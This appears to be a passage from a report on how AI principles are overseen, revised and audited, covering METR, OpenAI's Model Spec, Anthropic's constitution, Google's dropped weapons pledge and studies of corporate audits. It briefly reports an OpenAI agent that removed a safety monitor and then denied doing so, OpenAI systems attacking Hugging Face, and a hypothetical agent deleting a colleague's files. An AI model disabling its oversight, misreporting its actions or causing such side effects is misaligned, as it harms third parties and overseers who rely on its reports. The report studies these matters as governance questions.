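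Apollo Research makes a strong case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need inside information. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Even before release, a model can do harm inside the company developing it, and some risks depend on whether staff respond properly to warnings, which nobody can find out by testing the model.

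The table shows what each group could do:

| Overseer | See | Advise | Publish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | What Google chose to bring to it | Yes, but it never met | Google planned a summary | No |
| Axon's board | Some products before launch | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAP's external panel | What SAP brings to it | Yes | SAP's decision | No |
| SAP's internal committee | High-risk uses | Yes | SAP's decision | Yes, on the company's behalf |
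| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed models, records and staff | Yes | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No |
| OpenAI's safety staff | Far more than outsiders | Yes | Within company rules | Only if OpenAI's leaders act on their findings |

Axon's board is a difficult case for the argument. Its members knew enough about the drones to vote on them and were independent enough to denounce the company publicly. They failed to prevent the announcement because they had no power to stop it, and more knowledge or independence would not have given them that power.

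METR's work at Anthropic fits better, but not perfectly. Its lightweight October review appeared without redactions, whereas the study based on much deeper access lost most of its best evidence. The topic may explain the difference, though, because the speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than misalignment. METR still disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning level after getting deeper access, but readers were less able to check its reasoning.

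The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that insiders' findings can stop a release when the company's leaders are prepared to act on them. The dismissals show that insiders may risk their jobs when they disagree with the company about what they can share. Insiders also miss problems despite their access. The same commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

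Much of the tension comes from letting the company control access, and that can change. A bank can't send its supervisors away because it dislikes their findings. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, largely because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that many of its employees have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify them under the rules for accountants. METR discloses these ties itself. It also says, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it never meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight.

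Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its criticisms of the August report. Those criticisms suggest that Gyges was too pessimistic about whether METR would challenge Anthropic in public, but they don't resolve the objection about authority or the question of who should pay evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

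The bank could reduce the tension without waiting for a new law by giving different powers to different people. An internal committee that knows the model well could delay a release, and only the bank's board could overrule it, giving its reasons in writing. Outside reviewers on a fixed contract could publish their findings. The two groups would also need to talk freely, so the bank should write down in advance what any employee may tell the reviewers without asking a manager.

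## Changing the principles themselves

A committee with real power can hold the bank to its principles, but that helps little if a principle is wrong or missing.

Suppose the bank starts offering small loans at very high interest. The model passes its fairness tests, but a third of the borrowers in each group end up deeper in debt. Stricter fairness tests would not help, because the bank already treats the two groups alike. The bank needs a principle about not harming its customers.

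In the nurse's case, by contrast, "be fair" already covered people with career breaks, and the committee only had to notice them and write a norm. So before changing a principle, reviewers can ask whether any reasonable reading of it would have given the right answer. If so, they should change the norm or the requirement instead. Either change could count as double-loop learning, but a new requirement usually affects one model, while a new principle affects every system the bank runs and everyone who relied on the old wording.

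A principle can also be too strict. If the bank had promised never to collect data on ethnicity, an exception for discrimination tests would weaken the promise but might leave many applicants better off. Reviewers therefore can't assume that loosening a principle makes it worse.

### Medicine since 1847

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first code of ethics at its founding meeting in 1847. Under the code, patients had duties too, including "prompt and implicit" obedience to a doctor's prescriptions. The AMA's 1980 principles instead required doctors to respect patients' rights. By then, American courts had spent more than two decades developing the rule that doctors need a patient's informed consent, so the profession was partly catching up with the law.

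A lawsuit prompted another change. The 1847 code barred doctors from consulting with anyone whose practice rested on an "exclusive dogma", which mainly meant homeopaths. A later version told doctors not to associate professionally with unscientific practitioners, and the AMA applied this to chiropractors. Several chiropractors sued in 1976, arguing that the AMA was organising an illegal boycott. The AMA dropped the rule from its principles in 1980, and a federal judge ruled against the association in 1987. The rule may have kept some patients from useless treatment, but it also reduced the competition doctors faced.

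The American Medical Association (AMA) has nine short principles, which it last changed in 2001, and a much longer set of opinions on particular topics. In 2016, it finished an eight-year rewrite of the opinions without changing the principles. Most of its revisions are therefore to norms, such as these opinions, rather than to principles.

The ethics of medical research changed faster, in response to abuses. The first of the Nuremberg Code's ten conditions for experiments on people makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Taken literally, this rules out research on young children, who can't consent. Without that research, doctors would know less about which treatments are safe for children.

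The Belmont Report of 1978 dealt with this through a broader principle, respect for persons. Researchers must respect the choices of people who can decide for themselves and protect those who can't, for example by asking a parent's permission. The report also added a principle the Nuremberg conditions had not covered, justice in who bears the burdens of research. The Tuskegee study had shown the need for this principle, because its researchers put the whole burden on poor Black men.

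Better wording alone did not stop abuses. The German interior ministry required consent for experiments in 1931, before the Nazis took power, and the Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code. The 1974 National Research Act added some enforcement by requiring institutions that received federal research money to set up review boards.

### The OECD's 2024 revision

When the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, it asked for a report on them within five years, so a review was due by 2024 regardless of how AI developed. In the meantime, chatbots and image generators came into wide use. The OECD revised the principles in May 2024 and gave general-purpose and generative AI as the main reason.

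| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Systems that behave badly | No explicit mention of switching them off | People should be able to override, repair or safely decommission them |
| False information | Not mentioned | Those who build and run AI should address false information that it amplifies, while respecting free expression |
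| Privacy and fairness | Only fairness appears in the principle's heading | Both appear in the heading |

The OECD kept all five of its principles for those who build and run AI, and mostly added detail. The 2019 principle on safety, reasonably read, already required some way to switch off a dangerous system, so much of the revision was specification by the test above. The revision was still useful because a government or company can no longer claim that the principle leaves this open.

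### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The principles listed seven aims and four kinds of AI the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, and would adapt its approach as it learned.

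The version of 4 February 2025 has no such list. Google now commits to AI whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A reviewer applying the 2018 text mainly had to establish whether a product was a weapon, whereas now someone chosen by Google has to weigh the weapon's benefits against its risks.

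In a blog post explaining the revision, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security". They did not explain why the pledges in particular had to be removed.

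Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning its own red lines and argued that voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Parul Koul, the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained that the company had not consulted its employees or the public.

Google's supporters can reply that armies will use AI anyway, and that a careful supplier is better than a careless one. That is a serious argument, but Google could have made it in 2018, when it promised the opposite. A pledge like this matters most when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to drop it.

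### OpenAI's Model Spec

Some AI developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has had one, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has a level of authority. Users and developers can override the defaults but not the highest-level rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. For example, a user can ask the model to make fun of them.

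Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the company's principles, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Changes usually follow public feedback, problems in testing, new company policies or new products. The company tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do.

If training teaches a model to act against the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Either can be the right response, as it was for the bank. But a company could use the same procedure to rewrite any rule that its model keeps breaking.

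Old editions make this easier to detect. OpenAI archives every edition of its Model Spec from the second (12 February 2025) onwards. In March 2026, the company released a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. Newer models did better, though OpenAI notes that this is partly because it judged older models by newer rules. An outsider could use the archive to check whether a new model still meets the old rules.

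OpenAI presented the February 2025 edition as a defence of intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the next few revisions that the company announced there:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | New principles for agents, including limits on side effects; a separate top level of authority, called "root" |
| October 2025 | Guidance on users with signs of delusion or mania; a rule against encouraging emotional reliance on the model |
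| December 2025 | Extra protection for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Guidance on false premises and on the model's own limits; removal of advice meant for older models |

Removing text can be harmless. For example, the Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training.

The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, lists no later edition up to 24 November. The October edition groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their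 instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar overall. He welcomes a new section that requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. But OpenAI played down two former sections, "love humanity" and "be curious", and described this as retiring style guidance. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

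OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and it deletes a colleague's files. The colleague loses the files but has no say in what the user tells the agent. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment from the AI model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The new edition also has a root-level rule that the model must treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

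*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes the announcement and mentions the "expanded guidance" on side effects, but not its lower rank. Readers would have to check the list of changes to learn about the lower rank.

### Anthropic's constitution

In May 2023, Anthropic published its first constitution for its model Claude, a list of separate principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Later that year, the company asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It added one of the resulting principles, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

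In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons for its guidance. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the document "a detailed description of Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior". Anthropic worries that a model trained on narrow rules will learn the wrong lesson from them. The constitution gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

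OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Claude as its primary audience. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. The document doesn't fully fit some specialised models.

Many people inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models. Asking the models is a sensible way to find passages they misread, but their feedback is weaker evidence that the principles are good, because Anthropic had trained them on its earlier views. It is also harder to test a model against reasons than against rules. A reviewer can count how often a model fails to recommend professional help, but two reviewers may disagree about whether it showed good judgement. But publishing the reasons lets critics challenge them and helps Anthropic see when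 a principle no longer serves its purpose.

### A change of vocabulary at OpenAI

A company can also change what it stands for gradually, without revising any document. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for such a change in OpenAI's public language between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". They counted terms for 75 concepts year by year, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages about ethics.

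Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, and the word appeared only in his previous job title at Uber. In 2024, the website articles mentioned ethics seven times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. Ethics was more common in research publications, where 31 of 180 mentioned it, usually in passing.

The yearly figures for ethics on the website add up to 16, but the group's own reading of the articles implies at least 21 mentions. This discrepancy is far too small to affect the gap between ethics and safety. Raw counts can also mislead because they rise when a company publishes more and because words can change their meaning. "Policy" was very common in 2017 and 2018 because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, as Wilfley and colleagues point out.

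Wilfley and colleagues argue that talking about safety and alignment favours technical staff and pushes questions of justice aside. They also conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing, using ethical language or procedures to look responsible without changing its conduct. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI hardly ever uses the word "ethics", so it is an odd example of ethics washing unless it uses "safety" for the same purpose. Showing that would require comparing OpenAI's words with its conduct, which they leave to future research. An organisation can also address ethics without using the word, as the OECD does in its principles.

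The counts do show what OpenAI chose to emphasise, and a reviewer who only compared official editions of its principles would have missed this.

### From a list to a layered framework at Stanford

A Stanford Law School project records changes to its AI Life Cycle Core Principles in unusual detail. The principles began in March 2023 as a flat list of 37, with definitions. The school's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* describes how the project is rebuilding the list on the model of a legal restatement, which turns many court decisions into clear rules with comments and illustrations. Because there are few court decisions about AI so far, the project relies mainly on published standards. By August 2026, it had linked 47 of them to its principles.

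The new framework is meant to have a layer of principles that state standards people can apply, a comment on each explaining what the standard does and doesn't require, and a separate commentary on developments in the law. The project also identifies the stages of a system's life at which each principle matters most. For accountability, these are the initial design, the review before release, and monitoring afterwards. The principle that people should be able to interpret a system now has three levels: checking what the system is doing, judging whether its recommendation fits the situation, and learning from its reasoning.

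Updates can happen as often as every day. A log records what changed, why, and what remains unresolved. Few organisations record unresolved issues, though doing so would help the bank's next committee a great deal.

Most of this adds detail to principles without changing them, and the detail doesn't always help people decide what to do. The fairness entry in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles* mentions unintended "disparate treatment", anonymous data, honest marketing and intellectual property. The bank's engineers still couldn't tell from it whether to choose equal approval, error or repayment rates. Linking a principle to a standard shows that a recognised body supports it, which is useful to an auditor, but doesn't show that following it makes lending fairer.

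The new framework is also hard to compare with the original. Stanford Law School criticises the first definition of privacy as accurate but "inert". The table of principles now defines privacy in much more detail, and its notes cover an announcement from May 2023, two months after the list first appeared. A change log is most useful when readers can also see each earlier version in full.

### Telling learning from lowering the bar

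Five questions can help reviewers judge a revision:

1. Did the organisation publish a reason for this particular change?
2. Did evidence prompt it?
3. Who gained?
4. Could the people affected object before it took effect?
5. Can anyone still read the old text?

The medical cases are a useful test because people have had decades to judge the results. The Belmont Report does well because the commission that wrote it was responding to known abuses and published its reasons. By law, no more than five of the commission's 11 members could be researchers who experimented on people. Clearer rules on studying children benefited future patients as well as researchers.

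The AMA's decision to drop its rule on unscientific practitioners does worse on the third question, because the association was facing a lawsuit over the rule. But the decision was probably right, since a court later found the boycott illegal. An organisation can improve its principles for selfish reasons, so a poor result should make reviewers ask for a better justification without assuming that none exists.

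Here is how the questions apply to Google's revision and to OpenAI's change to its principle on side effects:

| Question | Google, February 2025 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published reason? | For the new principles, but not for dropping the pledges | For the new edition; the listed change to side effects gives none |
| Evidence? | Rapid progress in AI and competition between countries | None cited for this change |
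| Who gained? | Google, which can seek more military work, and its government customers | Users who want fewer restrictions on agents, and OpenAI, which sells them |
| Chance to object first? | The employees' union says there was none | OpenAI had taken public comments on earlier editions, and invited more on this one after publishing it |
| Old text readable? | Yes, in the 2018 announcement | Yes, in the archive |

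Google weakened its own standard by removing a clear limit without explaining what it had learned that made the limit wrong. OpenAI's change is smaller and harder to judge. The rest of the edition strengthens human oversight, and the lower rank may make little practical difference. But Constantin notes that a week before the new edition came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That incident is a reason to want strict rules on side effects, or at least an explanation for relaxing one.

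People could accept every entry in the table and still disagree about whether those facts count as evidence against a principle. Someone who thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how much democracies need advanced weapons may regard Google's pledge as a mistake that the company was right to correct. A pacifist would say the war made the pledge more important.

The third question is also less revealing, since a company nearly always gains something from a revision. OpenAI's extra rules for teenagers protect them, but may also protect OpenAI from lawsuits. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of the Model Spec. A more useful question is whether anyone lost a protection, and whether that person had a say. People whom a government watches with Google's technology, or whose files an agent deletes, are unlikely to have had a say.

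The questions don't have fixed weights either. An archive takes almost no effort to keep, so it should count for less than evidence, but without one nobody could ask the other questions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, keeps the full wording of each former safety goal, with the date the company set it and what became of it. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its public bounty programme. It declared the goal complete in October, and readers can compare that claim with the original wording.

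The bank could make it harder to loosen a principle than to tighten one. Before a looser version took effect, it would publish the old and new wording side by side, explain the difference, and give refused applicants three months to respond. For a year afterward, it would test its models against the requirements it had derived from the old principle, so that everyone could see who had lost protection.

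## What happens when organisations try it

The bank is imaginary, and most of the procedures it has borrowed are proposals or small pilots. The drug company AstraZeneca, however, published a set of principles, turned them into internal rules and paid an outside firm to check how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months and described what happened in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

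The audit at AstraZeneca was, like SMACTR, an ethics-based audit. Mökander and Floridi say this kind of audit can assess the past or present behaviour of a person, an organisation, a process or a piece of software. An auditor can therefore audit a company without examining any of its AI systems, as happened at AstraZeneca.

### AstraZeneca's principles and rules

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees when its board published the principles in November 2020. They say that the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". The company's business areas operate independently, so each could design its own way of governing AI as long as it followed the principles. To help them, the company set up four things centrally:

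- a compliance document that breaks each principle into more specific statements;
- an online playbook with guidance on developing, testing and deploying AI, which the company keeps updating;
- a resolution board to review high-risk uses, and an internal consultancy to advise project teams;
- an audit by an independent firm, which took place in the last quarter of 2021.

The compliance document only partly turns principles into requirements. Under fairness, it says the company will "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and treat people and communities "fairly and equitably". An auditor could ask a team how inclusive its data are, but these statements don't specify how inclusive the data must be.

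The auditors came from a large professional services firm, whose name is confidential. They reviewed the company's overall structures and then looked more closely at selected projects, interviewing staff and reading documents. They preferred open questions to a checklist, asking, for instance, what evidence could show that a system was fair. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts discussed how to measure some property of a model.

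The two researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. They were not entirely disinterested, because AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the university administered the money, and both had already written in favour of ethics-based auditing. They acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to report good news, but much of their paper is about what went badly.

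### What counts as AI, and who chooses the projects

Staff disagreed about which systems the principles covered. One manager said their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics using "statistical techniques that have long been standard practice". Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a wide one would add paperwork for systems that had worked well for years.

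AstraZeneca stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. Its rules cover an automated test that helps sort patients into the arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. This is sensible, because the same calculation deserves more scrutiny when it affects how someone is treated.

The company had no complete record of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business areas to pick the projects they would examine in depth. Mökander and Floridi treat this mainly as a practical difficulty, but it also weakens the audit as evidence, because managers will be tempted to choose well-run projects. An organisation could avoid this problem by keeping a list of every model it uses and letting the auditors choose from it at random.

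### Different ideas of risk

The company's rules called for more control over riskier systems, but staff in different departments had different risks in mind. Many people in research and development worked directly with patients or their data, and they thought about harm to patients. Commercial staff usually thought about money and contracts. A sales tool and a research tool could therefore get the same rating for unrelated reasons.

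Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same legal compliance checks everywhere, but adapting the more open-ended questions about risk to each business area. Adapting the questions could leave people's blind spots in place. If a sales team thinks only about contracts, someone from outside the team needs to ask what its software might do to patients.

### Systems from outside suppliers

The auditors also asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data. For systems that AstraZeneca had bought or developed with partners, staff often couldn't say. One participant had asked a partner for access to the data and failed to get it.

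If a company applies strict rules only to what it builds itself, teams have a reason to outsource their riskiest projects. Mökander and Floridi therefore want companies to hold the systems they buy to the same requirements, and to add ethical criteria to their existing procurement process. If the bank bought credit scores from another company, it would need to negotiate access to test results before signing the contract, because it would have much less influence afterwards.

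### An audit without tests

The audit included no technical tests of any model and no review of source code, datasets or outputs, which surprised some staff. One complained that the discussion was only about basic assumptions and complete documentation, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi argue that auditing processes requires less access to confidential data, and that better processes can improve systems that nobody has built yet. But they accept that this kind of audit cannot verify a system's effects over time. An AstraZeneca project with excellent records could still have had a model that worked badly for some patients, and the audit might have missed it. SMACTR includes a testing stage that could reveal such a problem.

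### What the audit cost and what it changed

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to three or four people working full time over that period. The surrounding work took more effort. About four full-time staff coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. If they did so throughout both years, they spent about eight person-years on it, compared with a little over one for the audit. The company took more than six months to write the principles and another year to spread them through the business. When the auditors arrived, people in some parts of the organisation still didn't know about the compliance document.

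Some of the audit's most visible effects came before it started. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. This is a good reason to set the date of a review in advance. The preparation also worried several interviewees, who thought the company was focusing too much on getting ready for one event.

Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the difficulties of auditing rather than measure its effects on AI systems. They don't report what the auditors concluded about any particular project. Their study covers one audit, so it can't show whether AstraZeneca corrected the problems or whether a second audit found fewer. It is good evidence that a large company can afford to audit itself against its principles, but it doesn't show whether patients benefited.

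### What 161 studies say has improved

A single company that volunteered for an audit may not be typical. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all the papers themselves, without generative AI. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review.

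In early studies, many developers had never considered fairness or explainability part of their job. Those who tested for bias often did so after a public scandal, or because one enthusiast had started asking questions. Since 2023, more studies have described regular testing procedures, specialised jobs and internal oversight committees. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Teams also consult users more, though usually after settling a product's main features.

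Part of this trend may come from the choice of interviewees. In most of the studies, researchers interviewed different people at different times, and those who recruit from newly created responsible-AI teams will hear about more responsible-AI work. A study by Vaast avoids this problem because it used interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is more convincing than a comparison of two unrelated groups, but it still relies on the practitioners' opinions.

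The studies also come mostly from Western countries. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Only nine included anyone from Asia.

### What has not improved

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. More than 120 report that practitioners lack the necessary knowledge or training, and more than 100 report that the available tools and policies are too abstract for real projects. Because these figures count papers, they can't be used to estimate what proportion of companies have each problem.

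The lack of knowledge can make a review misleading. In one study, many practitioners applied all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their model with the measures they had picked. Morley and colleagues had worried about this when they called such tools too flexible. Other practitioners deleted the column for sex and assumed they had dealt with bias.

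Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, all regulated industries, found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave the work to people with the right expertise or supported them in doing it. The bank could have the same problem even if it copied every requirement from the earlier examples.

Time is short too. Staff who test for bias usually have to fit into a schedule that product teams have set, and senior managers tend to resist when the tests would delay a launch. Start-ups find it hardest to make room for this work. Practitioners told researchers about four ways to win support:

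- make the work easier to do;
- point to long-term profits and the company's reputation;
- show that customers are asking for it;
- invoke regulation.

Appealing to profit can backfire, because a company that tests for bias to protect its reputation may lose interest once nobody is watching. Regulation seems to be a stronger argument, and it can change what companies do even before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues found that companies had hired staff and written policies because they expected new laws.

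### Committees without authority

The review contains less about whether oversight bodies work. It discusses a proposal for algorithm review boards, modelled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still fairly rare, and that many existing ones lack clear authority, resources or a place in the normal development process. But they also report that leading companies have been setting up steering committees and oversight boards. Both findings could be true if companies are more willing to create committees than to give them power.

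Deng and colleagues compare this with what happened after the United States banned discrimination at work. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created personnel departments and complaints procedures. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman showed that these structures could exist without any real reform, and courts sometimes accepted them as evidence that an employer had been diligent. Deng and colleagues suspect that this, known as symbolic compliance, is starting to happen in AI, but they don't claim to have measured it. If they are right, counting a company's committees, policies and completed forms is a poor way to judge its review cycle.

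Their tally of methods shows why so much remains uncertain. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why people find a task difficult, but they can't establish that a new procedure made a difference. There is also little research on today's most capable systems. Most of the studies were about older predictive models like the bank's, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different.

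### What product managers do

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers which features of a workplace go together with responsible behaviour. Product managers coordinate the people building a product and are usually accountable for releasing it on time. Engineers and in-house ethicists often see them as the people who decide whether to act on an ethical concern. Google funded the research, and Mittelstadt is one of the seven authors.

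Researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people online. All the respondents said they worked in product management and used generative AI, but only about half described themselves as product managers. Most of the others worked in areas such as marketing, design or engineering.

About 80% of respondents had taken at least one of eight steps towards using generative AI responsibly. The most common was protecting data privacy, at 47%. Thirty per cent had tested for bias, 25% had audited a tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means trying to make a system misbehave. When employees were asked about obstacles, 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like, which reflects the gap between principles and practice.

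Smith and colleagues then looked at whether people were more likely to take each step if they also reported certain conditions at work. Committed leaders, a set of AI principles and a policy on generative AI were each associated with all eight steps. The strength of the association is given as an odds ratio:

| Condition at work | Weakest association | Strongest association |
|---|---|---|
| Committed leaders | 1.94 | 4.42 |
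| AI principles | 1.83 (protecting privacy) | 7.06 (taking ethics training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (auditing tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight steps. The exceptions were protecting privacy and making systems more transparent, for example by documenting a dataset. One person can often do these things without asking for a budget.

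### Why "fourteen times more likely" is misleading

Smith and colleagues write that some practices were up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than chances. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 5% of people at companies without an AI policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which is a chance of 0.76 ÷ 1.76, or 43%. That is a big increase, but it is about 8.6 times the original chance.

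The difference is larger for common practices. If 25% of people at companies without principles took ethics training, an odds ratio of 7.06 would mean that 70% did at companies with them, just under three times as many. The odds ratio of 14.44 is also imprecise, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing.

Even a precise figure would not show that writing a policy makes people test their systems. There are several other explanations:

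- A company that already tests its systems may write a policy to describe what it does.
- A cautious company, or one with a nervous legal department, may adopt both the policy and the tests. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the size of the company and its industry, but not for how cautious it was.
- The same person answered both sets of questions. Someone who has taken ethics training is more likely to know that the company has principles, and someone who likes their employer may give generous answers throughout.

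Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce principles and training as one programme. If so, copying only the principles might achieve very little. All eight steps are also things that staff do, and somebody could take the training, test for bias and still release an unfair product.

### Everyone thinks somebody else decides

The interviews reveal more than the survey about how a concern gets lost. Product managers thought their job was to uphold standards that senior managers had set, not to decide whether an ethically doubtful product should go ahead. Some at larger companies assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

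At the bank, an engineer who is worried about career breaks might tell the product manager and consider the matter closed. The product manager might assume the compliance team had checked the model, while that team might be waiting for someone to report a problem. Each would be acting reasonably, but nobody would investigate the engineer's concern.

They are also rewarded for releasing products. One interviewee explained that promotions depended on it, so telling people to stop without showing them how to proceed would be "a disaster for the company". Triggering reviews automatically would help, because no individual would have to risk a promotion by asking for one.

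### Four moments at which a concern can disappear

Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation for much of this, so it helps to look at people whose main aim is to do good. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and civil society about AI systems that detect human trafficking, assess the risk of forced labour or support victims. Almost everyone in this field wants to end exploitation, but ethical concerns were still lost. The interviews point to four moments when this can happen.

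People can fail to notice a concern, which Do-Ngoc and Carmel call a failure of perception. One interviewee looked for signs of trafficking by combining visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. When the interviewer raised the risk of racial profiling, the interviewee had nothing to add. The work focused on finding hidden victims and gave the interviewee no ready way to think about people the system might wrongly suspect.

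People may also notice a concern but decide, at the moment of judgement, that something else matters more. An investigator argued that exploiters have no right to privacy and was willing to use any available data. Another interviewee, who built tools for police and border agencies, thought human rights justified giving up some investigative power, because identifying individuals was much riskier than spotting general patterns. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want such trade-offs written down, with the name of whoever made them, so that other people can object. They don't say which interviewee was right.

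Someone who has judged what should be done may be unable to do it. The developer of a tool for assessing forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its intended users, but had a fellowship that provided neither the money nor the contacts. The developer lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished. Others passed the responsibility on, including a technology developer who said that the ethics of a tool were a matter for whoever applied it.

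Finally, the concern has to become a lasting part of the system, which Do-Ngoc and Carmel call materialisation. A team that built a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no user accounts, has a quick-exit button and resets after two hours of inactivity. Other projects had less lasting results. One interviewee described tools that nobody maintained after the staff left.

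The nurse's complaint could fail to bring about a lasting fix at any of these points. The bank might never count refusals of people with career breaks. If it did, the head of lending might decide that fixing the model would cost too much. An engineer who disagreed might have no authority to change it. And if the engineers did fix it, their successors could undo the work two years later when they replaced the model. Ethics training might help the bank notice the problem, but it wouldn't give an engineer the authority to act.

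### Recording what a team decided to leave out

Decisions that left no trace in the finished product may be the hardest to review. The developers of a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff liked the idea, but the team rejected it, judging that the photographs could put workers in danger.

A reviewer who examined the tool later would see no photographs and no sign that anyone had considered using them. A new developer might even add them, thinking they were an obvious improvement. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend keeping a record of the alternatives a team rejected and why. The record would take the bank very little effort and would give reviewers something to check at each review besides the model.

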